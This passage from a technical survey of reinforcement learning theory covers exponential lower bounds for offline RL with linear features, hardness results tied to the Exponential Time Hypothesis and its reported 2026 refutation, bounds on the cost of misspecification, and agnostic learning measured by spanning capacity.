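Offline RL can require exponentially many samples even with only two actions. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves this for a setting where the Q-functions of all policies are exactly linear in d features and the data cover every direction of the feature space equally well. In supervised learning, a number of samples polynomial in d would then be enough for accurate predictions on any test distribution.

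Their example has k = d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each of the H steps. Action 1 always leads to the special state of the next step. Action 2 keeps the agent in its own column. Under action 1, the ordinary states have perpendicular feature vectors e₁, …, e_k of length 1, and another k perpendicular vectors serve for action 2. The special state has the feature vector

(e₁ + … + e_k) / √k

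which also has length 1. The data contain each ordinary state and action equally often, but never the special state.

Suppose that every ordinary state at the last step is worth r. Adding k equal values and dividing by √k multiplies them by √k, so by linearity the special state at that step must be worth r√k. One step earlier, action 1 leads from each ordinary state to this special state and is therefore worth r√k too. The special state at that earlier step must then be worth rk. Going back through all H steps, the special state at the start is worth

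r · (d/2)^(H/2)

Small rewards in the special states, which the data never show, make these values correct.

In the ordinary states, the reward is 0 until the last step, when it is 1 or −1 with mean r. The starting state has value 0 if r is 0 and value 1 if r is (d/2)^(−H/2). The data in the two cases differ only in the mean of the last reward, and detecting a nonzero mean r in such noise takes about 1/r² samples, which is (d/2)^H. With d = 20 and H = 10, the nonzero r is 0.00001 and the learner needs about 10 billion samples.

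Least squares multiplies its errors in the same way. With a million rewards from the last step, the estimate of r is off by about 0.001. The estimate for the special state is off by √10 times as much, and it becomes the target for the ordinary states one step earlier. After ten steps the error is about 100, although the true value is either 0 or 1. The estimate is right on average, but its variance grows exponentially with H.

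No algorithm can do better on this example, because the data lack the necessary information. In the two-state example of the 1990s, one particular algorithm diverged, but a different one could have solved the problem. The same limit applies to choosing a policy. If the agent can either accept a sure reward of ½ or enter the starting state of this example, it has to know whether that state is worth 0 or 1 to choose correctly.

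An agent that can collect new data can avoid the problem by using the total rewards of complete episodes as targets, as in Lattimore and colleagues' policy iteration. A polynomial number of samples is then enough.

### How much shift is tolerable

Wang, Foster and Kakade also derive what least squares can guarantee when the features are exact. Let C_h measure how much more weight the states one step ahead can put on any direction of the feature space than the data at step h do. The squared error of the estimated return is at most of the order of

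C₁ · C₂ · … · C_H · dH⁵ · √(d log(dH/p) / N)

where N is the number of samples per step and p is the allowed probability of failure. In the hard example each C_h is about d/2. But even much smaller factors add up over a long task. For 30 steps, a factor of 1.1 per step gives a product of 17, and a factor of 2 gives a billion. The product stays bounded for every horizon only if the factors exceed 1 by about 1/H on average.

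In 2021, Ruosong Wang and others tested whether features from neural networks they had trained on the same task would prevent such growth in offline methods. The errors still grew substantially, and the methods were stable only when the distribution shift was very mild. This suggests that the mechanism behind the artificial exponential examples also operates outside them.

In the hard example, the special states are missing from the data, so concentrability is infinite. Amortila, Jiang and Xie pointed out in 2020 that, with discounting, a missing state can make learning impossible with any amount of data. Suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward, and B leads back to itself and gives an unknown reward at each step. Let the single feature be γ in A and 1 in B. The true values have this ratio, so some weight w represents them. If the data contain only transitions from A, each one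 gives the equation γw = 0 + γ·w, which is true for every w.

Including B in the data would solve this case. In general, though, Foster, Krishnamurthy, Simchi-Levi and Xu proved in 2021 that realizability and finite concentrability together are not enough, because the number of samples needed can still grow with the number of states. This confirmed Chen and Jiang's conjecture that realizability cannot replace completeness. When states vastly outnumber samples, the learner rarely sees any state twice, so it can't average out the noise in a backup state by state. It has to average across states using a function class. Realizability guarantees that this class contains the true value function, but not that it contains the backups of the wrong candidates the learner has to reject.

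### What restores a guarantee

Completeness rules out the example with the special states. The backup of the function that is 0 everywhere is the immediate reward, which, except at the last step, is 0 in all ordinary states and positive in the special state. A linear function that is 0 in all the ordinary states must also be 0 in the special one, so this backup is not in the class, even though the true Q-function is.

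Under completeness, errors add up from step to step instead of multiplying, so a polynomial number of samples is enough if the data cover the features well. Many positive results ensure completeness by assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features.

Another approach replaces completeness with a second realizability assumption, this one about how often states and actions occur. In Jiang and Xie's identity, the error in a policy's estimated return is the sum of the gaps between the estimate and its backup along the policy's path. The data follow a different distribution, but the learner can correct for this by weighting each transition by the density ratio, which is how much more often the policy visits that state and action than the data do. The gaps are not squared in this sum, so the noise in the next states averages out and no class has to contain any backups.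 The density ratio is unknown, so the learner needs a second function class that contains it, and then looks for a value function whose weighted gaps sum to nearly zero for every candidate ratio in that class. The data must still cover the policy's path.

Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan showed in 2025 that when concentrability is finite and the Q-functions of all policies are linear, data made up of whole trajectories can restore a guarantee that separate transitions do not provide. A trajectory records what followed a state over many steps, so the learner doesn't have to infer this from single transitions and estimates.

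Many function classes fall between complete classes and the worst examples. Zanette's *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* gives error bounds for these classes that depend on the size of the class, concentrability, and how badly the class is aligned with its own backups. If the class is realizable, the bounds contain no fixed term for the inherent Bellman error, so more data can remove all of the error. Poor alignment increases the number of samples needed, exponentially in the worst examples.

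### Enough data but too much computing

All the lower bounds so far are on the number of samples a learner needs. Even with enough samples, a learner may be unable to compute a good policy in a reasonable time.

Kane and colleagues proved the first result of this kind for linear features. They assume that Q* and V* are both linear, transitions are deterministic and there are only two actions. Under these assumptions, a polynomial number of samples is known to be enough, but unless NP = RP, no randomised algorithm can reliably find a policy within ¼ of the optimum in time polynomial in d. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. RP contains those that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time without ever wrongly answering yes. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ.

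The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in NP. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to set v variables to true or false so that every clause holds. Kane and colleagues use formulas with at most one solution and turn each formula into a decision process. Each state is an assignment together with a clause it violates, and the agent must flip one of the three variables in that clause. Since the solution satisfies the clause, it differs from the current assignment in at least one of these variables, and flipping that variable brings the agent a step closer to the solution. A small change to this process reduces the three actions to two.

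Finding the solution gives a large reward. Running out of time yields so little reward on average that an agent with a polynomial number of episodes will almost certainly see only zeros.

The number of wrong variables is a linear function of the current assignment, with weights given by the solution. If true is 1 and false is −1, an assignment w to v variables has (v − ⟨w, w*⟩)/2 wrong variables, where w* is the solution. A low-degree polynomial in this number is linear in products of a few variables, so these products can serve as features. As in the earlier constructions, the weights encode the unknown solution.

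The obstacle here is computation, not the number of samples. An agent with a simulator and unlimited computing power can repeatedly find an assignment that satisfies every clause it has seen so far and query the corresponding state. Either the assignment is the solution, or the state shows a violated clause that is new to the agent. For a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, the agent needs at most 431 queries, but it has to solve a 3-SAT problem before each one.

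The hardness again depends on noise, here in the rewards. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) note in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that if the rewards were also deterministic, an algorithm could solve the problem in time of order dH.

The assumption that NP and RP differ rules out only polynomial running times. For stronger bounds, researchers used the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every randomised algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cv) for some constant c > 0. In 2022, Kane and colleagues used it to derive a quasi-polynomial lower bound, which grows faster than any polynomial in d but slower than an exponential. They could not go further because the small reward for running out of time would eventually have given the learner information. The 2023 paper divides the search into rounds and makes the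 reward shrink as the agent flips more variables, so a learner sees only zeros unless it plays exponentially many episodes. The resulting lower bound on running time is exponential in the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best algorithm in the paper takes time exponential in the smaller of d and √H.

Efficient algorithms exist for an agent with a simulator if all policies have linear Q-functions. In *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, Karimi and Tan (2025) assumed linearity only for a given set of policies and required the agent to compete with the best policy in that set. They proved that coming within 0.05 of the best is NP-hard when the set consists of greedy policies, which choose the action with the highest linear score. For softmax policies, which choose actions at random with probabilities that depend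 on the scores, they proved an exponential lower bound on running time under the randomised exponential time hypothesis.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI proved that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Its algorithm, which Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, solves 3-SAT with n variables in time

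2^( O( n · log log n / √(log n) ) )

up to a factor polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for large n it falls below cn for every constant c > 0. Another refutation followed within days in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The algorithms are deterministic, and a deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomised one, so the randomised version of the hypothesis is false as well.

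The lower bounds on running time that assumed the hypothesis have therefore lost their support.

| What is linear | Lower bound on running time | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* and V* | more than polynomial in d | NP ≠ RP | stands |
| Q* and V* | quasi-polynomial in d | randomised hypothesis | no longer supported |
| Q* and V* | exponential in about min(d^(1/4), H^(1/4)) | randomised hypothesis | no longer supported |
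| Q-functions of greedy policies | more than polynomial | P ≠ NP | stands |
| Q-functions of softmax policies | exponential in about d^(1/3) | randomised hypothesis | no longer supported |

Karimi and Tan also describe the softmax problem as NP-hard, a weaker claim that does not depend on the hypothesis. The refutation does not affect the sample lower bounds, because they do not depend on any assumption about computing time.

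The unsupported bounds may still be true, as Fortnow notes about the hypothesis's consequences in general. The reinforcement learning proofs show how to turn a fast learning algorithm into a fast 3-SAT algorithm, but not the reverse, so the new 3-SAT algorithms do not yield a fast learning algorithm.

The translation also remains valid. By the 2022 argument, a learner with a running time of d^(O(log d / log log d)) would solve 3-SAT formulas with at most one solution in time 2^(O(v/log v)). This would be a further breakthrough, since it is faster than OpenAI's algorithm. One could recover the quasi-polynomial bound by assuming that no algorithm solves these formulas in time 2^(O(v/log v)). The 2023 bounds already ignore logarithmic factors, so a similarly weakened assumption would probably restore them in nearly the same form. But these assumptions are less convincing than the old one, because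 the exponent has now fallen below every fixed multiple of v and there is no obvious reason for it to stop just above v/log v.

So far, nothing has changed for computations of realistic size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. The algorithm is also far from running in polynomial time, so it gives no reason to doubt that NP and RP differ. Fortnow notes that even a subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(o(1))), and the new result is far from that.

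## How small the price of misspecification can be made, 2020 to 2026

Bellman completeness and good coverage rule out the exponential examples, but in practice a function class is at best nearly complete. Since 2020, theorists have worked out for several settings how much a small misspecification must add to the final loss, even with unlimited data. Their results range from no growth in the error to unbounded growth.

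For an agent that collects its own data, Zanette and colleagues settled the matter up to constants and logarithms. They measure the misfit by the inherent Bellman error I. Over K episodes of H steps, with d features per step, the regret of their algorithm is of order

H · d · √K + H · √d · I · K

The first term is the loss from learning, whose average per episode shrinks toward zero. The second term remains, because the agent can lose about √d · I at every step of every episode, however long it learns. With d = 100, H = 10 and I = 0.0001, that loss is about 0.01 per episode. The loss from learning falls to the same level only after about 10 billion episodes, so misspecification is the smaller problem in any realistic run.

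A matching lower bound shows that neither term can be made smaller. The factor √d is the same one Lattimore and colleagues found for a single decision, and over H decisions the losses only add up. Whether such an algorithm can run in reasonable time remained an open question.

### The square root in offline learning

Offline learning can be more expensive. If the data cover the whole state space, fitted value iteration still loses an amount proportional to I. But recordings usually come from people or programs that act sensibly, and few driving records show a car going off a cliff. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require the data to cover only one comparison policy. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most

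(coverage factor) · (polynomial in d and H) · ( √I + 1/√n )

where n is the number of recorded transitions and the coverage factor is small if the data cover the comparison policy well. An inherent Bellman error of 0.0001 thus enters the bound as 0.01. To halve its contribution, the designer has to make it four times smaller. Even for I = 0, this was the first guarantee for complete linear classes under such weak coverage.

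Golowich and Moitra also prove that no algorithm can avoid the square root, even with two features, two steps and four actions. Their example uses the fact that, with linear features, the data cover a comparison policy if they only contain the direction of its average feature vector. Suppose that at the second step the agent chooses between two actions with feature vectors close to (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and that all the data point in the direction (0, 1). The learner can infer that the second reward weight is 1, but the first could be 1 or −1. One action is therefore worth about 2 and the other about 0, and the learner cannot tell which is which. A policy that chooses each action with equal probability has the average vector (0, 1), so the data cover it, and it earns 1.

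In the construction so far, the learner could also toss a coin, so the proof adds a row of states in which the second entries of the two vectors are 1 + ℓI and 1 − ℓI, with ℓ running up to 1/√I. For I = 0.0001, the row has 100 states, and the entries at its far end are 1.01 and 0.99. Always taking the action with the larger entry there earns 0.01 more than tossing a coin. A second row is the same except that the two actions are swapped. A comparison policy that reaches both far ends equally often can always take the better action at each, and the data still cover it because the first entries cancel.

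To keep up, the learner must consistently choose one way at one end and the other way at the opposite end. But the features of neighbouring states differ by only about I, so a misfit of that size can hide which of two neighbours the agent will reach. If the learner behaves differently in the two, the first entries no longer cancel, and the unknown weight can turn the difference into a loss of about the same size. The learner's average first entry must go from about 1 at one end to about −1 at the other in 200 steps, so it must change by at least 0.01 in some step. The learner can lose about 0.01 there, or choose almost at random and lose about 0.01 at the ends.

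The algorithm makes the same trade-off. It adds random noise of size σ to its weights before it picks the action that looks best, which makes its behaviour change gradually between similar states. The error from the misfit scales like I/σ, so it shrinks as the noise increases. But more noise also makes the agent lose reward on clear choices, roughly in proportion to σ. The sum I/σ + σ is smallest at σ = √I. For I = 0.0001, the sum is 0.02 at σ = 0.01, but about 0.1 at σ = 0.1 and about 1 at σ = 0.0001.

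The positive result applies only to very accurate function classes. With ten features and ten steps, I must be below a small constant times 0.00001. The lower bound is also limited, because the comparison policy in its proof is not optimal in its environment. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss could be proportional to I if the data covered the optimal policy.

### Estimating the value of one policy

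Amortila and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler task, in which the learner chooses no actions and only estimates a fixed policy's value function from recorded transitions of that policy. The starting states of these transitions follow a distribution μ, which may differ from the policy's own distribution. The bound α · ε + statistical error is called an oracle inequality because it compares the learner with an oracle that is given the best function in the class. Amortila and colleagues looked for the smallest possible α with unlimited data, a question that others later asked about sequence models.

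The classic method for this task is least-squares temporal differences (LSTD). Instead of iterating, it solves directly for weights at which the estimate and its own backup agree as far as the features can detect. With a single feature φ, and s′ for the state after s, the weight is

w = E[ φ(s) · reward ] / E[ φ(s) · (φ(s) − γφ(s′)) ]

Let m be the misfit, the true value function minus its best linear fit on the data. The paper derives an exact formula for the error of LSTD:

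best weight − LSTD weight = γ · E[ φ(s) · m(s′) ] / E[ φ(s) · (φ(s) − γφ(s′)) ]

With several features, a matrix A replaces the denominator. Ordinary regression has no such error, because the misfit of the best fit is uncorrelated with the features, so E[φ(s) · m(s)] is zero. LSTD depends on the misfit one step later, which can be correlated with φ(s).

For example, suppose state 1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, which gives no reward and leads back to itself. The feature equals 1 in both states, half of the data comes from each, and γ = 0.9. The true values are 1 and 0, so the best constant is ½, and the misfit is ½ in state 1 and −½ in state 2. The next state is always state 2, so the numerator is 0.9 · (−½) = −0.45, and the denominator is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. LSTD therefore returns 5, which is 4.5 above the best constant. Its root-mean-square error is 4.53, about nine times that of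 the best constant.

An estimate of 5 is far from the true values of 1 and 0, but it would be exactly right for another process that produces the same data. Suppose the learner sees states only through their features, a condition called aliasing. All its transitions then look alike, except that half of them give a reward of 1. The data would be the same if both states gave a reward of 1 with probability ½ at every step, and both values would then be 5. The best function has no error on that second process, so if a learner returns anything other than 5, the ratio of its error to the best function's is infinite. No method can therefore guarantee a ratio below 9 for both processes.

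In general, the factor for LSTD in the average norm is at most

√( 1 + (γx/y)² )

Here x is the most that one step of the process can enlarge a function, after projection onto the features and relative to the function's size on the data. It is large when common states in the data lead to rare ones. The quantity y is the smallest singular value of A after normalising the features, which is close to zero when the equation for the weights barely determines them. In the example, x is √2 and y is 0.1, so the bound is 12.8. If 99% of the data comes from state 1, x rises to 10 and the factor to about 90.

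A good value of one quantity doesn't make up for a bad value of the other. Amortila and colleagues found, partly by random search, a process with five states, two of them missing from the data, in which x is finite but y is zero and no method has a finite factor. The value functions that fit the data form a plane, and the linear functions form a line. Here the line lies within the plane, so every linear function could be the true value function. Tilting the line slightly out of the plane makes the factor finite, and the factor falls as the angle grows.

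The paper's results for the best possible factor are as follows, where z is the smallest singular value of A without the normalisation.

| States in the data | What the learner sees | Factor in the average norm | Factor in the worst-case norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| some missing | states, or only features | about √(1 + (γx/y)²), unbounded | about 1 + (1+γ)/z, unbounded |
| all | only features | about √(1 + (γx/y)²), unbounded | 2/(1−γ) |
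| all | states | 1 | 1 |

"Unbounded" means that no single number limits the factor for all problems. In every setting marked unbounded, LSTD's factor is within a constant of the best possible, at least where the factors are large. No algorithm with the same information can give a much better guarantee there, so the designer needs different data, different features or a further assumption such as completeness.

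The quantity x disappears in the worst-case norm because a small worst-case misfit is a much stronger assumption, which limits the misfit even in states missing from the data.

The entry 2/(1−γ) is 20 for γ = 0.9. A learner can attain it by treating each distinct feature vector as a state and solving the resulting model. In the two-state example with nearly all the data from state 1, the best constant has a worst-case error of ½, while this method returns nearly 10, which gives an error of nearly 10 in state 2. The paper's theorems and this example both give 2/(1−γ), although its summary table prints 1/(2(1−γ)) for this case, which would be 5.

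The factor of 1 in the last row is less useful than it looks. A learner that sees every state and has unlimited data can estimate all the transition probabilities, compute the value function exactly and then find the best linear fit. But this requires visiting every state many times, which function approximation is meant to avoid.

With less data, the factor can be larger again, even when states appear in the data as often as the policy visits them in the long run. For such data, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's classical analysis bounds LSTD's factor by 1/√(1−γ²), which is 7.1 at γ = 0.99. Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright showed in 2020 that LSTD's factor is the best possible when the number of samples is below roughly the square root of the number of states.

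### Regression that ignores small differences

Learning a good policy usually involves fitting backups by regression, then using them in states that are rarer in the data. Under this shift, least squares can have a squared error of C · ε², where C is the largest ratio between test and training frequencies. In the three-state chain, the function (0.95, 0.95, 0.95) was off by ε = 0.05 everywhere. The function (1, 1, ½) had the same training error because small improvements in the common states offset its large error in the rare state 3.

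In their 2024 paper on covariate shift, Amortila and colleagues remove those tiny gains from the comparison. Their method, disagreement-based regression, compares two functions only at inputs where they differ by at least a threshold τ. It returns the function f that minimises

max over g in F of the average of 1[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ ] · ( (f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)² )

where y is now the label of input x, and the bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

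In the chain with τ = 3ε = 0.15, the comparison excludes states 1 and 2 because the two functions differ there by 0.05, which is less than τ. In state 3 they differ by 0.45, and the squared error is 0.0025 for the first function and 0.25 for the second. The comparison therefore clearly favors the first function, provided that the data contain enough visits to state 3 to measure the difference.

The general argument is just as short. Let f̄ be a function in the class that is within ε of the truth everywhere. Wherever a rival differs from f̄ by 2ε or more, the rival is off by at least ε, so it cannot beat f̄ there. With enough data, f̄ therefore loses to no rival, and the function that the method returns can lose to f̄ only by a small statistical error. Where the returned function differs from f̄ by less than 3ε, it is within 4ε of the truth, which contributes at most 16ε². The other inputs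 contribute at most another ε², plus the statistical error. In total,

squared test error ≤ 17 · ε² + O( C · log|F| / n )

The factor C now multiplies only the part of the error that more data can remove. For ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the remaining part falls from 0.25 to at most 0.0425. If C is small, the constant 17 may outweigh the gain. A variant reduces the constant to 10 but learns more slowly. Nobody knows the best possible constant.

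The method needs no information about the test distribution, and it can choose τ from the data if ε is unknown. But the misfit has to be small in the worst case, not just on average. If the class contains only (1, 1, ½), every method that returns a member of the class is off by ½ in state 3. The method is also hard to run, because switching inputs on and off makes the optimisation neither smooth nor convex, and the paper gives no efficient way to solve it.

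Amortila and colleagues put this regression into an existing offline algorithm that has to fit backups. If a worst-case error of ε affects both realizability and completeness, and C is now the concentrability, the loss is of order

( ε + √(C · log|F| / n) ) / (1−γ)

With least squares, the misspecification term would be ε√C/(1−γ). For ε = 0.001, C = 100 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.1, compared with 0.01 here, ignoring constants. An online version loses about εH per episode in the long run. It works if some fixed distribution covers all policies in this way, even though the agent doesn't know that distribution.

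These results are consistent with the √d lower bounds because they assume a different kind of coverage. Suppose a million actions have nearly perpendicular features in a few thousand dimensions. A few thousand well-chosen actions are enough to cover all directions of the feature space, but with such data the factor √d is unavoidable. To cover every action in the sense of concentrability, the data must contain each of the million actions, so C is at least a million. Disagreement-based regression then avoids the √d, but it needs enough data to try every action. It is also consistent with Golowich and Moitra's square root, because their data cover one comparison policy and leave others uncovered.

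### Features with more structure

The factor √d applies to the worst-case features. For sine and cosine waves in one variable, Maran and Szepesvári reduce it to a logarithm. They extend this result to products of such features in m variables, where the growth is of order the logarithm raised to the power 2m−1. If the logarithm is 10, this is 10 for one variable, 1,000 for two and 100,000 for three, so with several variables the result helps only when the regression penalty is extremely small. The growth is slow because a misfit in one region has little effect on predictions far away. For online learning, they enforce this separation by dividing the domain into regions and fitting each one separately.

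Sparsity, where only k of the d weights are nonzero, also helps. In *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, Du, Yang and Wang (2024) extend Dong and Yang's result from one decision to H decisions. They assume that at every level some sparse linear function is within ε of Q*, and that the total reward is at most 1.

One could apply the method for single decisions at the last level, then use its estimates as targets for the level before. The estimates would have to be accurate for every action, since any of them may matter for an earlier choice. Du and colleagues prove that guaranteeing an error below 2ε for all n actions takes at least 0.9n samples, even with a single feature.

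A small example shows where the 2 comes from. Let the feature be ε for every action and the weight either 1 or −1, so the predicted rewards are all ε or all −ε. If every action tried so far pays 0, both weights are still possible, and an untried action may pay 2ε or −2ε. Any estimate of its reward is off by at least 2ε in one of the two cases.

Working level by level therefore doubles the error each time. After 20 levels, an error of 0.001 grows to about 1,000, although the total reward is at most 1.

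Du and colleagues' own method avoids this by not estimating every action. It keeps a finite list of candidate weight vectors for each level. In each round, it goes through the levels in order and picks the candidate with the highest average predicted value in the states that the earlier picks lead to. It runs the resulting policy and measures the average gap at each level, which is the predicted value minus the sum of the reward and the next level's predicted value. If no gap is larger than about 2ε, it returns the policy. Otherwise, it deletes the picks whose gaps exceed this threshold and starts another round.

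The method never deletes a nearly correct candidate. Such a candidate predicts at most ε more than the true value, and the pick at the next level has the highest average prediction there, so its average is at least the true value minus ε. The gap is therefore at most 2ε. When the method stops, its prediction for the starting state is at least the optimal value minus ε and exceeds the policy's actual return by at most the sum of the gaps. The loss is therefore at most about 2Hε, or 0.04 for the 20 levels described above. The number of samples grows like d^k, so the method is practical only for very small k.

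The factor of H cannot be removed. Suppose that at each level of a binary tree, one action gives a reward of ε and the other gives none. A function that assigns both actions the same value can be within ε of Q* and contain no information about which is better. An agent that has this function but cannot experiment earns Hε/2 less than the optimal return on average.

An agent that can experiment would soon find the right action at each level, so the full proof makes the rewards harder to find. It divides the H levels into blocks of T levels, and in each block only one of the 2^T action sequences gives a reward of ε. Getting within Hε/(2T) of the optimum with probability 0.9 takes at least 0.1 · T · 2^T samples. For H = 100, this lower bound is 16 samples for a loss of 10ε, but 2.1 million for a loss of 2.5ε. With a polynomial number of samples, the loss remains proportional to Hε up to a logarithmic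 factor.

### Penalising distance from a reference policy

Every loss above that depends on the misfit is at least proportional to it. The loss can be proportional to the square of the misfit if the objective itself discourages large changes in behaviour. Developers who train language models on human feedback often use such an objective:

reward − (1/η) · KL( policy ‖ reference policy )

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and a smaller η means a stronger penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by exp(η · value of the action) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A small error in the values therefore changes the probabilities only slightly.

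Suppose two actions are equally good and the reference policy chooses each half the time. If the estimated values are off by ζ and −ζ, the agent shifts some probability to the overestimated action for no benefit, and the objective falls by about ηζ²/2. With η = 10 and ζ = 0.01, the drop is about 0.0005.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, extend this kind of analysis to online learning over H steps. Here ζ is the worst-case distance from the class to the backups that the algorithm actually computes. Over T episodes, they bound the regret by the order of

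η · H² · D + η · H³ · T · ζ²

up to logarithms, where D measures the complexity of the class. Passing errors back through the episode gives a factor of H², and the misfit arises at H steps. For η = 1, H = 10 and ζ = 0.01, the misspecification term is 0.1 per episode, out of a possible reward of 10. For H = 100 it is 100, as much as the agent can earn.

The basic algorithm requires the value of ζ, though a standard procedure can try several values. Hong and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on the horizon can be improved. They also measure regret against the best policy under the penalty, which may earn less reward than the best policy without it.

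For a single decision, the misspecification term is ηTζ², with no factor for the number of features. This is hard to reconcile with the lower bounds of 2019. Suppose there are a trillion actions and the reference policy is uniform. One hidden action has reward δ, and the others have reward 0. If η is 2 ln(10¹²)/δ, the best policy achieves an objective of about δ/2, but an agent that has not found the hidden action gets about 0 at best.

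Random features in a million dimensions fit these rewards to within 0.015δ but carry no information about which action is right, so the agent loses about 0.5δ per round for many billions of rounds. Over that many rounds the complexity term is negligible, and ηζ² is only about 0.012δ. The gap between the bound and the actual loss grows with d, so a larger constant cannot fix the bound. An extra factor of d in the misspecification term, the square of the usual √d, would remove the conflict.

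## Asking only for the best policy in the class, 1999 to 2025

Most of the bounds so far compare the learner with an optimal policy, so a misspecified class adds to the loss. A weaker goal is to compete only with the best policy in a class Π that the designer supplies. The learner must return a policy whose expected return is within δ of the best in Π, whatever the environment. This goal is called agnostic because it does not require Π to contain an optimal policy. Misspecification then adds nothing to the guaranteed loss, which is measured against the best policy in Π, although that policy may itself be poor.

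Supervised learning has long had a theory of agnostic learning, where the goal is only to do nearly as well as the best member of a class. A class of yes-or-no classifiers is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, is finite. Gene Li's thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* looks for a similar theory for sequences of decisions.

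A designer also needs to know less to choose a good policy class than a good class of value functions. Taking the greedy policy for each function in a value class gives a policy class of at most the same size, and if the value class contains Q*, the policy class contains an optimal policy. The converse fails because an optimal policy does not determine the optimal values. On the three-state chain, always advancing is optimal whether the final reward is 1 or 0.6, but V* depends on that reward.

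### Judging many policies on the same data

Suppose that total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there are A actions. The learner could run each policy about 1/δ² times and keep the best, but the total number of runs would then grow in proportion to the number of policies. In 1999, Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng made this growth logarithmic with a method that needs a simulator.

From the starting state, the learner simulates every action once. It does the same from each resulting state, and so on for H steps, which produces a trajectory tree. A deterministic policy picks out one path through the tree, and the total reward on that path has the same distribution as in a real episode. One tree therefore gives a sample return for every policy in the class. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, all the average returns are within δ/2 of their true values with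 probability at least 1 − p if the number of trees is at least

2 ln(2|Π|/p) / δ²

The policy with the highest average is then within δ of the best. For a million policies, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.05, this takes 3,501 trees. The argument involves no value function and no assumption about the environment, but the trees are large. With two actions and 20 steps, each tree contains about 2.1 million transitions, and all 3,501 contain about 7.3 billion.

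Without a simulator, the learner can choose every action uniformly at random and evaluate the policies by importance sampling. The actions in an episode match those of a given deterministic policy with probability 1/A^H, so about A^H · log|Π|/δ² episodes are enough.

Agnostic learning is therefore always possible, but the number of samples it needs grows with the smaller of the number of policies and the number of action sequences. When there are few states, the number of state-action pairs can be smaller than both, and ordinary tabular methods then need fewer samples. For some policy classes, no method can do better than the smallest of these three numbers, even with a simulator.

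### Spanning capacity

Much of a trajectory tree may be useless because no policy in the class Π reaches it. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023), Zeyu Jia, Gene Li and colleagues defined a measure of the useful part. In a deterministic environment, each step h has some number of state-action pairs that at least one policy in Π reaches. The spanning capacity, written cap(Π), is the largest such number over all steps and all deterministic environments, so it depends only on the class.

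For example, suppose each policy takes action 1 in one special state of its own and action 0 everywhere else. With 50,000 states at each of 20 steps, there are a million policies. In a deterministic environment, always taking action 0 traces one path. A policy whose special state is off this path follows it to the end. Any other policy leaves the path at its special state and has only one way to continue, because it takes action 0 from then on. By step h there have been at most h places to leave, so the class reaches at most h+1 state-action pairs at that step. Its spanning capacity is H+1, or 21. Each trajectory tree needs at most 2 + 3 + … + 21 = 230 transitions, and the 3,501 trees need about 805,000 instead of 7.3 billion.

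With a generative model, spanning capacity determines the number of samples needed in the worst case, up to factors of H and log|Π|. That number is at least of order cap(Π)/δ² and at most of order H · cap(Π) · log|Π|/δ². The lower bound uses an environment that attains the capacity, with one reachable pair made slightly more rewarding than the others. Each query tests only one pair, so the learner has to search among all of them to find the better one.

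Some very simple classes still have an enormous capacity. Suppose the states are numbered, and a policy with threshold k goes right if the state's number is below k and left otherwise. The states can be arranged like a binary search, with state 4 first, then 2 or 6, then 1, 3, 5 or 7. The eight thresholds ½, 1½, …, 7½ then lead to eight different state-action pairs at the third step. With H steps, the same construction gives 2^H different pairs at the last step. Linear policies with two features include such thresholds, which fits the exponential lower bound that Du and colleagues proved for exactly linear policies.

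An environment's coverability is the smallest concentrability that any data distribution could achieve for the policy class. Spanning capacity is the largest coverability over all environments, so a particular environment may be much easier than this worst case. Gene Li proves that, in general, no algorithm can guarantee learning with a number of samples that depends on coverability instead of spanning capacity. In the counterexample, coverability is only 2, but the learner needs exponentially many samples even with a generative model.

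The counterexample is a combination lock. A secret sequence of H actions keeps the agent in a good condition, and only the full sequence earns a reward. A single wrong action puts the agent in a bad condition for the rest of the episode. The condition is hidden, and at each step the agent sees one of 2^(2H) observations, only 2^H of which belong to the good condition. It almost never sees the same observation twice, so it cannot tell when it went wrong. A distribution that samples both conditions equally would cover every policy well, but the learner cannot construct it.

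A value-based learner can exploit low coverability if its class F contains Q* and it can reset a simulator to states it has already visited. A number of samples polynomial in coverability, H and log|F| is then enough. The two results are compatible because a class F containing Q* for every possible lock would be so large that log|F| would be exponential in H. When the designer knows a moderately sized class that contains Q*, giving up that knowledge for an agnostic guarantee can greatly increase the number of samples needed.

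### When the agent cannot return to a state

To build a trajectory tree, the learner must try several actions from the same state. In a deterministic environment, it can return to that state without a simulator by repeating the actions that led there. In a random environment with many states, it may never see that state again.

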